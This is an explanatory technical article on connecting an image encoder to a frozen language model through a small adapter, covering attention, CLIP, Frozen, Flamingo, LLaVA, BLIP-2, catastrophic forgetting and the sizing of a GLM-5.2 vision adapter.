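# Adding vision to a frozen language model with an adapter

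## What the image encoder, the language model and the adapter each do

A language model trained only on text takes in words and produces words. Engineers can make it answer questions about pictures by connecting it to an image encoder, a second network already trained on images, which turns a picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers). A small new network between the two, the adapter, converts these vectors into ones the language model can use. In many such systems the language model is frozen, so training changes the adapter but not the language model's weights, the numbers it learned from text.

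The three parts can differ greatly in size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder of about 400 million weights to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion. They trained only the adapter, which has about 50 million weights, roughly 0.007% as many as the language model.

### Inside the language model

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a table, learned during training, that holds one vector for each token, called its embedding. A sentence of ten tokens becomes ten vectors of the same length. In GLM-5.2, each vector has 6,144 numbers.

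The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. Almost all of today's large language models use the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Each layer takes in one vector per position in the text and outputs one vector per position. The vector for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. Near the input, a hidden state carries little beyond the token itself and its place in the sequence. In later layers, it also carries information from the surrounding text, which attention moves between positions.

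From every hidden state, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. To update one position, the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it has access to. It divides these scores by the square root of the key length dₖ and applies the softmax function, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The result is the weighted sum of the values. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is:

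Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

A small feed-forward network follows attention and processes each position separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to their input vector, so a hidden state accumulates information as it passes through the layers. In a model that generates text, a mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. Vaswani and colleagues also used cross-attention, a variant in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. This gave their translation model access to the source sentence as it generated the translation, and cross-attention can give a language model access to an image in the same way.

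At the top of the stack, a final linear map turns the hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training on text adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a high probability. For a text y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability of the whole is the sum over its tokens:

log p(y) = Σₗ log p(yₗ | y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

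In the language model, only the embedding table takes tokens as input. The layers above it accept any vector of the right length, even one that doesn't correspond to a word. An adapter can therefore give them vectors computed from an image.

### Inside the image encoder

The transformer carries over to pictures with few changes, as Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, showed with their Vision Transformer. They cut an image into square patches, flattened the pixel values of each patch into one list, and mapped each list linearly to a vector. Patches then play the part that tokens play in text. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches with sides of P pixels, gives

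N = HW / P²

patches, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Halving the side of the patch quadruples the number of vectors, and the cost rises accordingly. A learned position embedding, added to each patch vector, records where in the picture the patch came from. There is no mask, so every patch can draw on every other. What comes out is a feature vector for each patch, describing it in the context of the whole picture. In the three model sizes that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained, these vectors had 768, 1,024 and 1,280 numbers.

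The features capture different things depending on the task the encoder was trained on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained theirs on labelled categories. Systems that combine vision and language often use an encoder from contrastive pretraining instead, as the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) explains. OpenAI trained the best-known example, CLIP, on 400 million images paired with text from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*).

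CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs and computes one vector for every image and one for every text. A linear map projects each vector into a shared space, where cosine similarity measures how nearly the image and text vectors in each of the N × N possible pairings point the same way. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion pairings per step.

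They had first tried the more obvious task of predicting the caption word by word. That model learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted which words occurred in the caption, regardless of order. Replacing the baseline's task with the contrastive one, matching pictures with texts, made learning four times as efficient as the baseline. Many captions can suit the same picture, and a model that only has to match them doesn't need to guess which wording somebody chose.

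The encoder attached to GLM-5.2, called MoonViT, has a similar origin. It comes from Kimi K2.6, a multimodal model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Baseten, the company behind the GLM-5.2 adapter, says in its post *GLM 5.2 With Vision* that Moonshot built MoonViT by further training SigLIP-SO-400M, which Google trained in 2023 with a variant of the contrastive method.

### Why the two do not fit together

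The encoder's output can't be fed straight into a language model, even if contrastive pretraining already ties images to language, because the two models use vectors of different sizes. In the specification of Baseten's *GLM-5.2-Vision (FP8)*, the released version of the combined model, the vectors from MoonViT have 1,152 numbers and GLM-5.2's token vectors have 6,144.

Padding with zeros would fix the length but not the harder problem, which is that the numbers mean different things in the two networks. CLIP aligns its images with its own text encoder, not with a separately trained language model, so there is no reason to expect a direction that represents "furry" in one network to represent it in the other. The directions can differ even between two language models. Lee and colleagues took the tokens that Kimi shares with Qwen3, a family of text models, and fitted the linear map (plus a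 constant shift) that best carried Kimi's embeddings onto Qwen3's. On tokens held out from the fit, the squared error was still 77% to 89% of the squared length of the target vectors.

The adapter learns to convert the image encoder's output into a series of image tokens, each a vector that stands for part of the picture. In the GLM-5.2 system, one image token covers a block of 28 by 28 pixels, because the adapter merges MoonViT's 14-pixel patches in groups of four.

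The trained adapter produces vectors that GLM-5.2 can use but that don't resemble the embedding of any word. The vector for a block that shows a dog's ear, for example, would not be close to the embedding of "ear". For each image token, Lee and colleagues found the most similar word embedding in GLM-5.2's entire vocabulary. The cosine similarity averaged 0.059, where 1 would mean the same direction, and random vectors of the same length scored 0.057.

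### What "frozen" means during training

Nobody can tell the adapter which vectors are correct, because nobody knows. The training data consist of images with accompanying text, such as captions or questions with answers, and the only thing that training scores is the text. For an image x and a text y, it maximises

log p(y | x) = Σₗ log p(yₗ | x, y₁, …, yₗ₋₁)

which is the language-modelling formula from above with the image added to what each token depends on. Where the data are questions and answers, the question counts among the preceding words, and only the tokens of the answer enter the sum.

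One training step runs like this:

1. The encoder turns the image into feature vectors, and the adapter turns these into image tokens.
2. The language model receives the image tokens together with the text and computes a probability for each correct next token.
3. The loss is the negative of the summed log-probabilities, so it is high when the model gave the right words little chance.
4. Backpropagation computes the gradients, which express how a small change in each number along the way would change the loss. It starts at the output and works back through every layer of the language model to the image tokens, and from there into the adapter.
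5. The optimiser uses the gradients to change the adapter's weights. It leaves the language model's weights alone.

During training, the error in a predicted word reaches the adapter only through the frozen language model's layers, which are differentiable even though their weights stay fixed. Each step has to run the large model forwards and then carry gradients back through it, so training takes a lot of computation even when the adapter is small. In some systems, the gradients also update the encoder.

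### An early example: *Frozen* (2021)

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) describes a system of this kind, called *Frozen*, built at DeepMind by Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues. Its language model had 7 billion weights and token vectors of 4,096 numbers. Its image encoder was a convolutional network, an older design than the Vision Transformer. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained the encoder from scratch, so it learned about images only from gradients passed back through the language model. The encoder averaged its grid of features into one vector for the whole image. A linear layer expanded that vector to 8,192 numbers, which formed two token-sized vectors placed before the caption. The researchers tried one, two and four vectors, and two worked best. They trained on about three million captioned images, and one pass through the data was usually enough.

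*Frozen* builds on prefix tuning, which adapts a language model to a task without changing its weights. Prefix tuning uses gradient descent to find a few vectors that work like a well-chosen prompt when placed before the text, though they need not correspond to any words. These vectors are the same for every input in prefix tuning, but in *Frozen* they change with the image.

Because an image is two more vectors in the sequence, a user can mix several pictures and pieces of text in one prompt, even though each training example was a single image-caption pair. This allowed few-shot tests, in which the prompt contains worked examples and no weights change. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tested *Frozen* on general questions about photographs (VQAv2) and on questions that require outside knowledge (OKVQA). *Frozen* had trained on captions but on neither question set. The table gives the percentage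 of correct answers with zero, one and four examples in the prompt.

| Version | VQAv2, 0 | VQAv2, 1 | VQAv2, 4 | OKVQA, 0 | OKVQA, 1 | OKVQA, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frozen* | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 12.6 |
| Language model also trained | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Trained with blacked-out images | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

Examples in the prompt helped, and the frozen language model did better than one that was updated during training. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute the second result to there being far fewer captions than there had been text in the original training. A version that had never received a picture (bottom row) still got 26.2% on VQAv2 with no examples. Seeing the image added only 3.3 points in that case and 4.9 points with four examples. Most of the score came from the text prior, which is what the language model would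 answer given the words alone.

*Frozen* could apply the language model's knowledge to pictures. Its training captions had general words such as "person" in place of proper names, so it could not have learned names from them. When shown an aeroplane and asked who invented it, the system at first gave a vague answer about an aerospace engineer. With two examples in the prompt, one pairing a microscope with Zacharias Janssen and the other a Model T with Henry Ford, it named the Wright brothers, though sometimes only after three or four attempts. Using a language model with 400 million weights instead of 7 billion lowered the four-example score on OKVQA from 12.6% to 6.6%.

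In another test, the prompt showed pictures of two kinds of object labelled with the invented names "dax" and "blicket", then a new picture to name. *Frozen* got 53.4% right after one picture of each kind and 58.9% after five, where guessing between the two names gives 50%. A method built for this sort of task reached 73.9% and 84.2%. With five invented names, *Frozen* did no better than chance. When the prompt instead ended with a question about a new photograph, worded with the invented names, *Frozen* answered 7.9% correctly after five pictures of each kind. That is poor, but the version trained without images got only 0.4%, so the pictures clearly helped.

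Tsimpoukelli and colleagues presented *Frozen* as a proof of concept, and its results fit that description. Oscar, a specialised system trained on VQAv2, scored 73.8% on that benchmark, nearly twice *Frozen*'s best few-shot result. The encoder was probably part of the reason, since it learned from three million captions, while CLIP had 400 million pairs. The two-vector bottleneck probably also hurt performance, because averaging the grid discards most of the information about where things are. The released GLM-5.2 system, by contrast, allows up to 4,096 image tokens per picture.

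Later designs mostly start from a pretrained encoder and pass on more of its output. Vo describes two main ways to feed this output into the language model. In the first, a projector maps the encoder's features to vectors the same size as token embeddings and inserts them into the input sequence, where the model's existing attention layers process them along with the words. The second, which DeepMind's Flamingo used in 2022, adds new cross-attention layers to the language model so that the text positions can draw on the image tokens.

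## Deciding whether to freeze the language model

The builder first has to decide whether to freeze the language model or let training change it. Lee and colleagues note that most current vision-language models are made by training the image encoder and the language model together, so freezing is less common. Freezing appeals most to someone who already has a good text model and wants to add images without changing how it handles text.

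Adding a projector to a frozen language model doesn't change its output probabilities for requests without images, because the input is still ordinary token embeddings and the weights are the same as before. (A design that adds layers inside the language model guarantees this only if the new layers contribute nothing when there is no image.) A company that has already tested its model on text doesn't need to repeat those tests. It can also use one copy of the weights to answer requests with and without images, which matters when the model has 743 billion weights.

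The guarantee doesn't cover requests that include an image. Image tokens change the hidden states of the words after them, which can affect anything the model does, including whether it refuses a harmful request.

Freezing also limits what training can teach. A projector only determines which vectors go into the language model, so it can't give the model a skill that no input would bring out. Lee and colleagues compare behaviour trained into an adapter to instructions in a prompt, because a stronger prompt can override that behaviour. They therefore consider any guarantee about behaviour weak if it depends on the adapter.

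### Memory and computation

A weight takes up much more memory during training than in use. In a common setup, each trained weight needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient and 12 for the optimiser, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages based on past gradients. For GLM-5.2 and its adapter, this gives:

- Training the whole language model: 743 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 11.9 terabytes
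- Training only the adapter: 49.5 million × 16 bytes ≈ 0.8 gigabytes

The second figure is 15,000 times smaller, but it leaves out the frozen weights, which still have to be in memory. At 2 bytes each, they take up another 1.5 terabytes. With them included, freezing reduces the memory requirement about eightfold. Whether or not the model is frozen, training also needs memory for the intermediate results that backpropagation uses, and the amount grows with input length and batch size.

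The saving in computation is smaller. For each weight matrix, an ordinary training step does three multiplications that take similar amounts of computation. They produce the layer's output, the gradient for its input, and the gradient for its weights. Freezing removes only the last, so it should save about a third of the computation in the frozen layers. In *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022), a training step on a system with 3.2 billion weights took 1.74 seconds with the language model frozen and 2.42 seconds when it was trained as well, so freezing saved 28% of the time.

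Low-rank updates are a compromise. They leave a weight matrix W as it is and add a correction to it:

W + BA

B is tall and thin and A is short and wide, so together they hold far fewer weights than W. If W has 6,144 rows and columns, it holds 37.7 million weights, while B and A with an inner dimension of 16 hold about 197,000. The method needs about as much memory as freezing the model. But the correction changes how the model handles text, unless the server omits it for requests without an image.

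### What happened when Flamingo's language model was not frozen

Freezing can also give better results, as Alayrac and colleagues found with Flamingo-3B, their smallest system. It combines a text model of 1.4 billion weights with a pretrained image encoder and new cross-attention layers. They trained one version with the text model frozen, one with it updated along with the rest, and one with it trained from random weights.

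Alayrac and colleagues tested each version with four worked examples in the prompt. The five tests were captioning photographs (COCO) and videos (VATEX), and answering questions about photographs (VQAv2 and OKVQA, also used to test *Frozen*) and videos (MSVDQA). The caption scores measure agreement with captions written by people, and the question scores are percentages of correct answers. For the overall score, they divided each result by the best published result on that test and averaged the five ratios.

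| Test | Frozen | Pretrained, then updated | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 86.5 | 81.2 | 74.8 |
| VATEX | 53.4 | 53.9 | 50.1 |
| VQAv2 | 55.8 | 47.4 | 45.6 |
| OKVQA | 42.1 | 33.7 | 31.5 |
| MSVDQA | 36.3 | 31.0 | 26.9 |
| Overall | 70.7 | 62.7 | 57.8 |

Compared with keeping the pretrained language model frozen, updating its weights lowered the overall score by 8.0 points, and starting from random weights lowered it by 12.9. The model's earlier training on text therefore raised the score by only 4.9 points when its weights were updated, compared with 12.9 when they were frozen.

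Updating the language model lowered scores on the three question-answering tests by 15% to 20%, with the largest drop on OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge. It lowered the photo-captioning score by only 6% and slightly raised the video-captioning score. One would expect this pattern if the model could still write captions, which made up much of its new training data, but had lost some of the knowledge it had learned from text.

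Alayrac and colleagues also explain the drop as forgetting. They tried to prevent it by mixing the language model's original training text back into the data, but freezing worked better. The results in *Frozen*, a year earlier, had also favored freezing. However, Flamingo-3B is a small model, and these runs used smaller batches and a shorter schedule than the final Flamingo models, so they are weak evidence of how well a large model would do after careful tuning on far more data.

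### Catastrophic forgetting

This problem is called catastrophic forgetting. A network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new because its abilities share the same weights, and gradient descent changes those weights in whatever way lowers the current loss. If the new data contain no examples of an old skill, the loss does not penalize damage to that skill.

Alayrac and colleagues inferred forgetting from tests that contained images. Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUDISTILL*, measured it with text-only tests. They continued training the projector and language model of nanoVLM, a small vision-language model with 460 million weights, on 17 datasets of images with questions or captions, fewer than 600,000 examples in all. They kept the image encoder frozen.

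The first three tests in the table below have no images. The two ARC tests consist of school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. DocVQA and InfographicVQA consist of questions about documents and infographics, and OCRBench tests reading text in images. The last column gives the results of a repair that Irawan and colleagues propose. All scores are percentages.

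| Test | Before | After ordinary tuning | After tuning with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 60.5 | 54.0 | 62.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.8 |
| HellaSwag | 40.5 | 32.6 | 39.4 |
| DocVQA | 76.9 | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| InfographicVQA | 35.7 | 28.2 | 33.0 |
| OCRBench | 76.0 | 72.6 | 60.0 |

Ordinary tuning lowered the average on the three text tests from 44.4% to 38.2%, a relative loss of 14%. That figure understates the loss, because nearly all of the questions have four options and guessing would score about 25%. The model lost about a third of its lead over chance.

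Irawan and colleagues conclude that the damage was mainly to language, and the steady DocVQA score supports this. But InfographicVQA fell by 21%, proportionally more than any of the text tests, so the damage wasn't confined to language. Training only on the eight sets they classed as language-heavy, which still consisted of questions about images, hardly helped, and the model averaged 38.4% on the text tests.

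The repair uses distillation, in which one model (the student) learns to match the output probabilities of another (the teacher). The teacher is a frozen copy of the language model from before it had any vision training. To give this text-only model access to the picture, Irawan and colleagues let it compute its own queries but attend to the student's keys and values, which include those for the image. The loss for each example is

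L = α · L(teacher) + (1 − α) · L(answer)

where L(teacher) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and L(answer) is the usual loss on the correct answer. Irawan and colleagues set α to 0.7 for the language-heavy data. They set it to zero for data that mostly involve reading documents and other text in images, since a text-only teacher gives poor guidance there.

This brought the text average back to 44.4%, but the OCRBench score fell to 60.0%. The tuned model was more likely to produce plausible text instead of the text on the page. It read the meaningless string "PEAEC" as "peace", rounded 5.04 to 5, and sometimes copied a number from the wrong line of a receipt. Preserving a model's language skill can therefore make it rely more on its text prior and less on the image.

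The experiment covers one family of very small models, with a single run of each version. nanoVLM had also gone through vision training before the experiment, so the 14% is the effect of further tuning. The effect of the original step from text model to vision-language model could be larger or smaller.

### The case for training both

Frozen systems have a weak record on harder tests. Two early ones, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, scored 34.0% and 27.6% on MMMU, a benchmark of questions with images from many academic subjects. Lee and colleagues report that the accepted explanation was the projector's limited capacity, and they trace that explanation to the 2024 paper on NVIDIA's NVLM models. Their own result casts doubt on it. GLM-5.2 reached 71.4% with an adapter of only 50 million weights, although it scored 63.6% with no image. A stronger language model evidently raises the score a great deal,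 but much of the increase doesn't depend on the image.

Developers with enough data and computing power usually use native multimodal pretraining instead of attaching vision to a finished text model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) uses this term in the strict sense, to mean training one model from scratch on text and images together. The model takes image patches as vectors in the same sequence as the text tokens. The loss covers only the text tokens, as it does for an adapter, but every weight can adjust to images from the start.

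In *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot AI's Kimi Team (2026) tested when to introduce images by training versions of a model on the same total amount of text and image data. One version's data was 10% image tokens from the beginning. Another trained only on text for the first 80% of the run and then on an even mix of text and images, which also comes to 10% image tokens overall. The early version did better on all six groups of tests, scoring 65.7 against 61.5 on reading text in images and 45.5 against 43.1 on factual knowledge in text.

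The differences are modest, and the comparison doesn't show whether to freeze the language model, because every version trained it. It also can't separate the benefit of starting early from that of using a lower proportion of images, since a fixed budget makes the two change together. But it is evidence against the idea that adding images late best protects a model's text skills.

Moonshot's researchers also tested text skills before and after reinforcement learning on visual tasks, a later stage of training that rewards correct answers. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 84.3% to 86.4%. Additional training on text might have raised the scores as much. Still, this is the opposite of what happened to nanoVLM, and it shows that training on images doesn't have to damage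 a model's language skills.

### How leading models of 2026 are made

The word "native" is used for more than one way of training a model. Kimi K2.5 began as Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. The Kimi Team then trained the language model and the image encoder together on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images. By comparison, Lee and colleagues used 131,072 conversations for supervised training of the GLM-5.2 adapter. Kimi K2.5 is not native in the strict sense, but it would also be misleading to call it a text model with vision added on, because about half of its training included images.

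Its successor, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3* (2026). Moonshot AI makes the weights available and calls the model natively multimodal.

The GLM family now has a model with built-in vision too. In *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026), Z.ai and Tsinghua University describe combining text and images from pretraining onwards, then using reinforcement learning on more than 30 kinds of task at once. They report that the model kept the coding ability of GLM-5-Turbo, its language-only base, and outperformed it on three coding tests. But skills that the reinforcement learning didn't cover still sometimes declined, especially those least related to the tasks it did cover.

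Other developers also train the language model. Irawan and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3-VL among the systems that do so. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes how the South Korean company Naver first trained the 8-billion-weight version of its HyperCLOVA X family on text alone, then extended the same network to images and sound.

Research on training from scratch gives some reasons to go further. Tong, Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, trained models on text, video and captioned images without starting from a language model, so that earlier text training couldn't influence the results. They found that visual and language data complemented each other and improved later performance. They also found that language benefits more from a larger model, while vision needs more data. A mixture-of-experts design reduces this mismatch. Each layer in such a model has many alternative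 sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so the model can be very large without every token passing through all of it.

Evidence also suggests that developers can plan native training much as they plan training on text. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model has to train on less data, and earlier work on language models established how to balance the two. *More Than Seeing* reports that native multimodal models face the same trade-off. It analyses its models with methods that Shukor and colleagues, among others, developed for such training in 2025.

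### When each choice is reasonable

The Flamingo results and the practice of 2026 are compatible. Flamingo's language model lost knowledge in a relatively small training run on web images and text. Moonshot and Z.ai train on much more data, include plenty of text, and have the resources to correct what goes wrong. A builder who unfreezes the language model without those resources is closer to the position of Alayrac and colleagues, or of Irawan and colleagues.

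Freezing makes sense when adding vision to a finished text model that people already rely on, particularly a very large one. It also makes sense when the builder has the model's weights but not its training data, since protecting old skills during tuning requires text that exercises them. The drawback is that the system is limited to what the language model can already do with the vectors it receives.

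Tuning the language model is more reasonable if the system is mainly for working with images and small changes to its text behaviour are acceptable. The builder then has to retest the model's text skills and its refusals, which tuning can weaken. Low-rank updates are worth trying first because they need little memory and leave the original weights intact.

Joint training suits a developer who is making a new model anyway and can include images for most of its training. Adding vision to an existing text model this way means repeating a large part of pretraining.

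A builder who is unsure can start with a frozen model and unfreeze it later if the adapter alone isn't good enough. Going the other way is harder, because an adapter trained with the altered weights may not work well with the original language model, even if the builder saved a copy of it.

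## Feeding the image in as extra input tokens

A projector places image tokens in the input sequence alongside the word embeddings, so the language model needs no new layers. A system of this kind answers a question about a picture in five steps:

1. The image encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, one per patch.
2. The adapter may merge neighbouring patches, which shortens the sequence.
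3. The adapter maps each patch, or each merged group, to a vector the size of a token embedding.
4. The software inserts these image tokens into the input sequence, either at the very beginning or at a marked place in the user's message.
5. The language model processes the whole sequence and writes its answer.

Lee and colleagues write this as a formula. For an image x, a question q and an answer a,

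p(a | x, q) = f(a | [Z; emb(q)]), with Z = P(E(x))

Here E is the encoder, P the projector, f the language model and emb(q) the embeddings of the question's tokens. The semicolon joins two sequences end to end.

The projector applies the same weights to every patch or merged group separately, so it can't relate one side of the picture to the other. The encoder has already passed information between patches, and the language model's attention layers can combine the image tokens with each other and with the words.

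Those attention layers impose a reading order on the image, because the usual mask lets an image token attend only to earlier positions. Lee and colleagues tested whether this hurts performance, since a picture has no first or last patch. They compared four adapters for a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, placing the image either at the start of the sequence or inside the message, and using either the usual mask or one that let all image tokens attend to each other. The four versions scored between 51.8% and 55.3% on MMMU, and between 32.5% and 33.6% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of that test. With one run each, chance could explain gaps of that size. The ordinary arrangement, with the image inside the message and the usual mask, had the highest MMMU score, so there is little reason to change it.

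### A single linear map

The smallest useful projector is a matrix W and a constant vector b, which turn each feature vector v into Wv + b. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) tested how well this method, which they called LiMBeR, works when the image encoder and the language model both stay frozen. Their language model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and embeddings of 4,096 numbers. For a CLIP encoder with features of 3,072 numbers, W has about 12.6 million weights. They trained the projector for 15,000 steps on CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web images.

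Merullo and colleagues compared three encoders trained with different amounts of language. BEIT learned from images alone, by predicting the contents of hidden patches. NF-ResNet50 learned to sort images into named categories. CLIP learned from full captions. As controls, they also tried an NF-ResNet50 with random weights and a BEIT further trained on image classification.

The caption columns below give CIDEr scores, which measure how closely the wording matches captions written by people. The VQAv2 columns give the percentage of correct answers with zero and four examples in the prompt.

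| Encoder | COCO captions | NoCaps captions | VQAv2, 0 | VQAv2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 43.9 | 33.3 | 40.3 |
| NF-ResNet50 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 39.2 |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 18.9 | 24.9 | 31.7 |
| BEIT with classification training | 51.0 | 45.3 | – | – |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | 4.8 | 5.0 | 25.3 | 37.4 |
| No image | – | – | 20.6 | 37.0 |

The captions show that a linear map can carry much of a picture's content. Training more than the map hardly helped. Merullo and colleagues also ran MAGMA, an earlier design that tunes the image encoder and adds trainable modules inside the language model. With the same CLIP encoder and GPT-J, it scored 47.5 on COCO captions and 41.5% on VQAv2 with four examples.

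The question-answering results are less impressive. With four examples, CLIP scored about 3 points higher than no image, and an encoder with random weights did about as well as no image. Even the captions may slightly overstate how much the system recognises in a picture. Merullo and colleagues point out that a model that recognises a beach may mention a sandcastle because the words often occur together, and sometimes the picture will happen to contain one.

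### What this implies for choosing an encoder

With BEIT, the language model got an animal's general look right but often not its kind. In a test on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, the caption named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NF-ResNet50 and 13% with BEIT. When BEIT's captions named the wrong animal, they tended to name a similar one. On average, the animal they most often confused with the right one shared 62% of its listed properties, such as stripes or claws, compared with 59% for CLIP.

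The linear map probably didn't cause BEIT's poor results. When Merullo and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the encoders' features, BEIT's features also did worse on fine distinctions. Training BEIT to classify images more than doubled its COCO score without changing its architecture, which suggests that an encoder needs training that teaches it to separate things that look alike but have different names.

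The comparison of CLIP with NF-ResNet50 is hard to interpret because the encoders also supplied different numbers of image tokens, 144 for CLIP and only two for NF-ResNet50. BEIT supplied 196, so a shortage of tokens can't explain its poor results.

An encoder trained to match images with text is the safer choice, especially with a simple adapter. MoonViT is such an encoder, and it had already worked with a language model. The most important of the encoder's other properties is the resolution it accepts, because an adapter can't recover detail that the encoder never received.

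### Adding a second layer

LLaVA made the linear projector popular. It connects a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a chat model, with one trained matrix (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). This simple connector made it quick to experiment with training data, and the paper left more elaborate connectors for later work. Vicuna was frozen only in the first stage of training, which updated the matrix alone. The second stage updated both. However, the survey *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) reports that training only the matrix was enough for the chat demonstrations but took longer.

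Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, replaced the matrix with a small network of two layers:

z = W₂ · GELU(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. It lets the adapter treat a feature differently depending on what else is in the vector. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear map.

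The gain in LLaVA itself was small. When Liu and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, the connector's second layer raised the score from 46.8 to 47.3 on GQA, a test with short answers about photographs, and from 26.3 to 27.8 on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended conversation. By comparison, moving from a language model with 7 billion weights to one with 13 billion raised the MM-Vet score from 31.1 to 36.1. But they also trained the language model, so it could adjust to the connector's output. The adapter's design may matter more when the language model is frozen and can't adjust.

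LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 image-text pairs to train its connector and 665,000 examples in the second training stage. It outperformed several systems with more complicated connectors trained on over a hundred million images. Many later developers adopted its two-layer connector.

### The size of the GLM-5.2 adapter

The adapter that Lee and colleagues trained for GLM-5.2 is also a two-layer network, with a merging step before it. This step joins the vectors of four neighbouring patches end to end into one vector of 4 × 1,152 = 4,608 numbers. Joining the vectors keeps every number, whereas averaging them would lose information before the adapter could learn what to keep.

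Baseten lists the components as a normalisation step, a linear layer, a GELU and a second linear layer, with sizes of 1,152, 4,608 and 6,144. The weights in the two linear layers are:

- First layer: 4,608 × 4,608 = 21,233,664
- Second layer: 4,608 × 6,144 = 28,311,552
- Total: 49,545,216

This agrees with the published figure of 49.5 million, as the constant vectors and the normalisation add only thousands more. The figure also confirms that patches are merged before the first layer. If that layer took one patch at a time, it would have only 1,152 × 4,608 weights, and the total would be 33.6 million.

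Merging also determines how much of the input an image takes up. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the encoder divided a picture into a 28 by 32 grid of 896 patches. Merging reduced the grid to 14 by 16, so the image took up 224 positions in the sequence. A prompt with 32 such pictures would need 7,168 positions, compared with 28,672 without merging.

### Compressing the image with learned queries

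With a projector, a larger image means more image tokens. A resampler breaks this link by producing a fixed number. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *BLIP-2*, built one called the Q-Former, short for querying transformer. (Flamingo's Perceiver Resampler, a year earlier, also used learned queries.)

The Q-Former starts with 32 trained query vectors of 768 numbers each, which are the same for every image. In each layer of a small transformer, the queries attend to each other, and in every second layer they also use cross-attention to read features from the frozen image encoder. Each query can learn to gather different information. A linear layer then maps the 32 outputs to the language model's embedding size, and the system places them before the text.

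The Q-Former severely compresses the image encoder's output. Its 32 outputs contain 24,576 numbers, while one of the encoders that Li and colleagues used produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 263,168 in total. The Q-Former has 188 million weights, nearly four times as many as the GLM-5.2 adapter.

Li and colleagues trained it in two stages because they thought that predicting captions through a frozen language model was not enough to connect it to images. The first stage leaves out the language model. The Q-Former processes captions as well as images and learns three tasks at once:

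- **Matching images with captions.** This is the same contrastive task as in CLIP, but the similarity is the highest one between the caption's vector and any of the 32 query outputs. A mask keeps the queries and the text from attending to each other, which would give away the answer.
- **Writing captions.** The text tokens can attend to the queries but have no direct access to the image, so the queries have to collect everything that the caption mentions.
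- **Checking pairs.** Queries and text attend to each other freely, and a classifier decides whether the image and caption belong together. Some of the false pairs are deliberately hard to tell from real ones.

In the second stage, Li and colleagues attached the frozen language model and trained the Q-Former and the linear layer on the usual text loss. They ran the first stage for 250,000 steps and the second for 80,000, on a collection of 129 million images. For their largest system, the two stages together took less than nine days on 16 GPUs.

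BLIP-2 answered 65.0% of VQAv2 questions correctly with no examples, compared with 56.3% for the 80-billion-weight version of Flamingo. It also had 54 times fewer trained weights. Flamingo scored higher on OKVQA, 50.6% to 45.9%. Li and colleagues suggest that this was because Flamingo's much larger language model contained more knowledge.

BLIP-2's VQAv2 result also depended on the language model, not just the Q-Former. BLIP-2 scored 65.0% with the largest FlanT5, a model trained to follow instructions. With OPT, which has 6.7 billion weights and no such training, it scored 52.6%, below the largest Flamingo. A smaller FlanT5 reached 63.0% with the same image encoder. The choice of image encoder mattered less, as replacing CLIP's with a larger one added 2.6 points with the smallest OPT and 0.7 with the smaller FlanT5.

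A compact adapter can also learn biases from its training data that affect the language model's answers. InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2, trained only the Q-Former on question-answering data, much of it with very short answers. When a user asked whether a picture was unusual and requested a detailed explanation, the model answered "yes". Liu and colleagues attribute this to prompts that didn't specify answer length, and to freezing the language model, which left the Q-Former to control the length through its image tokens.

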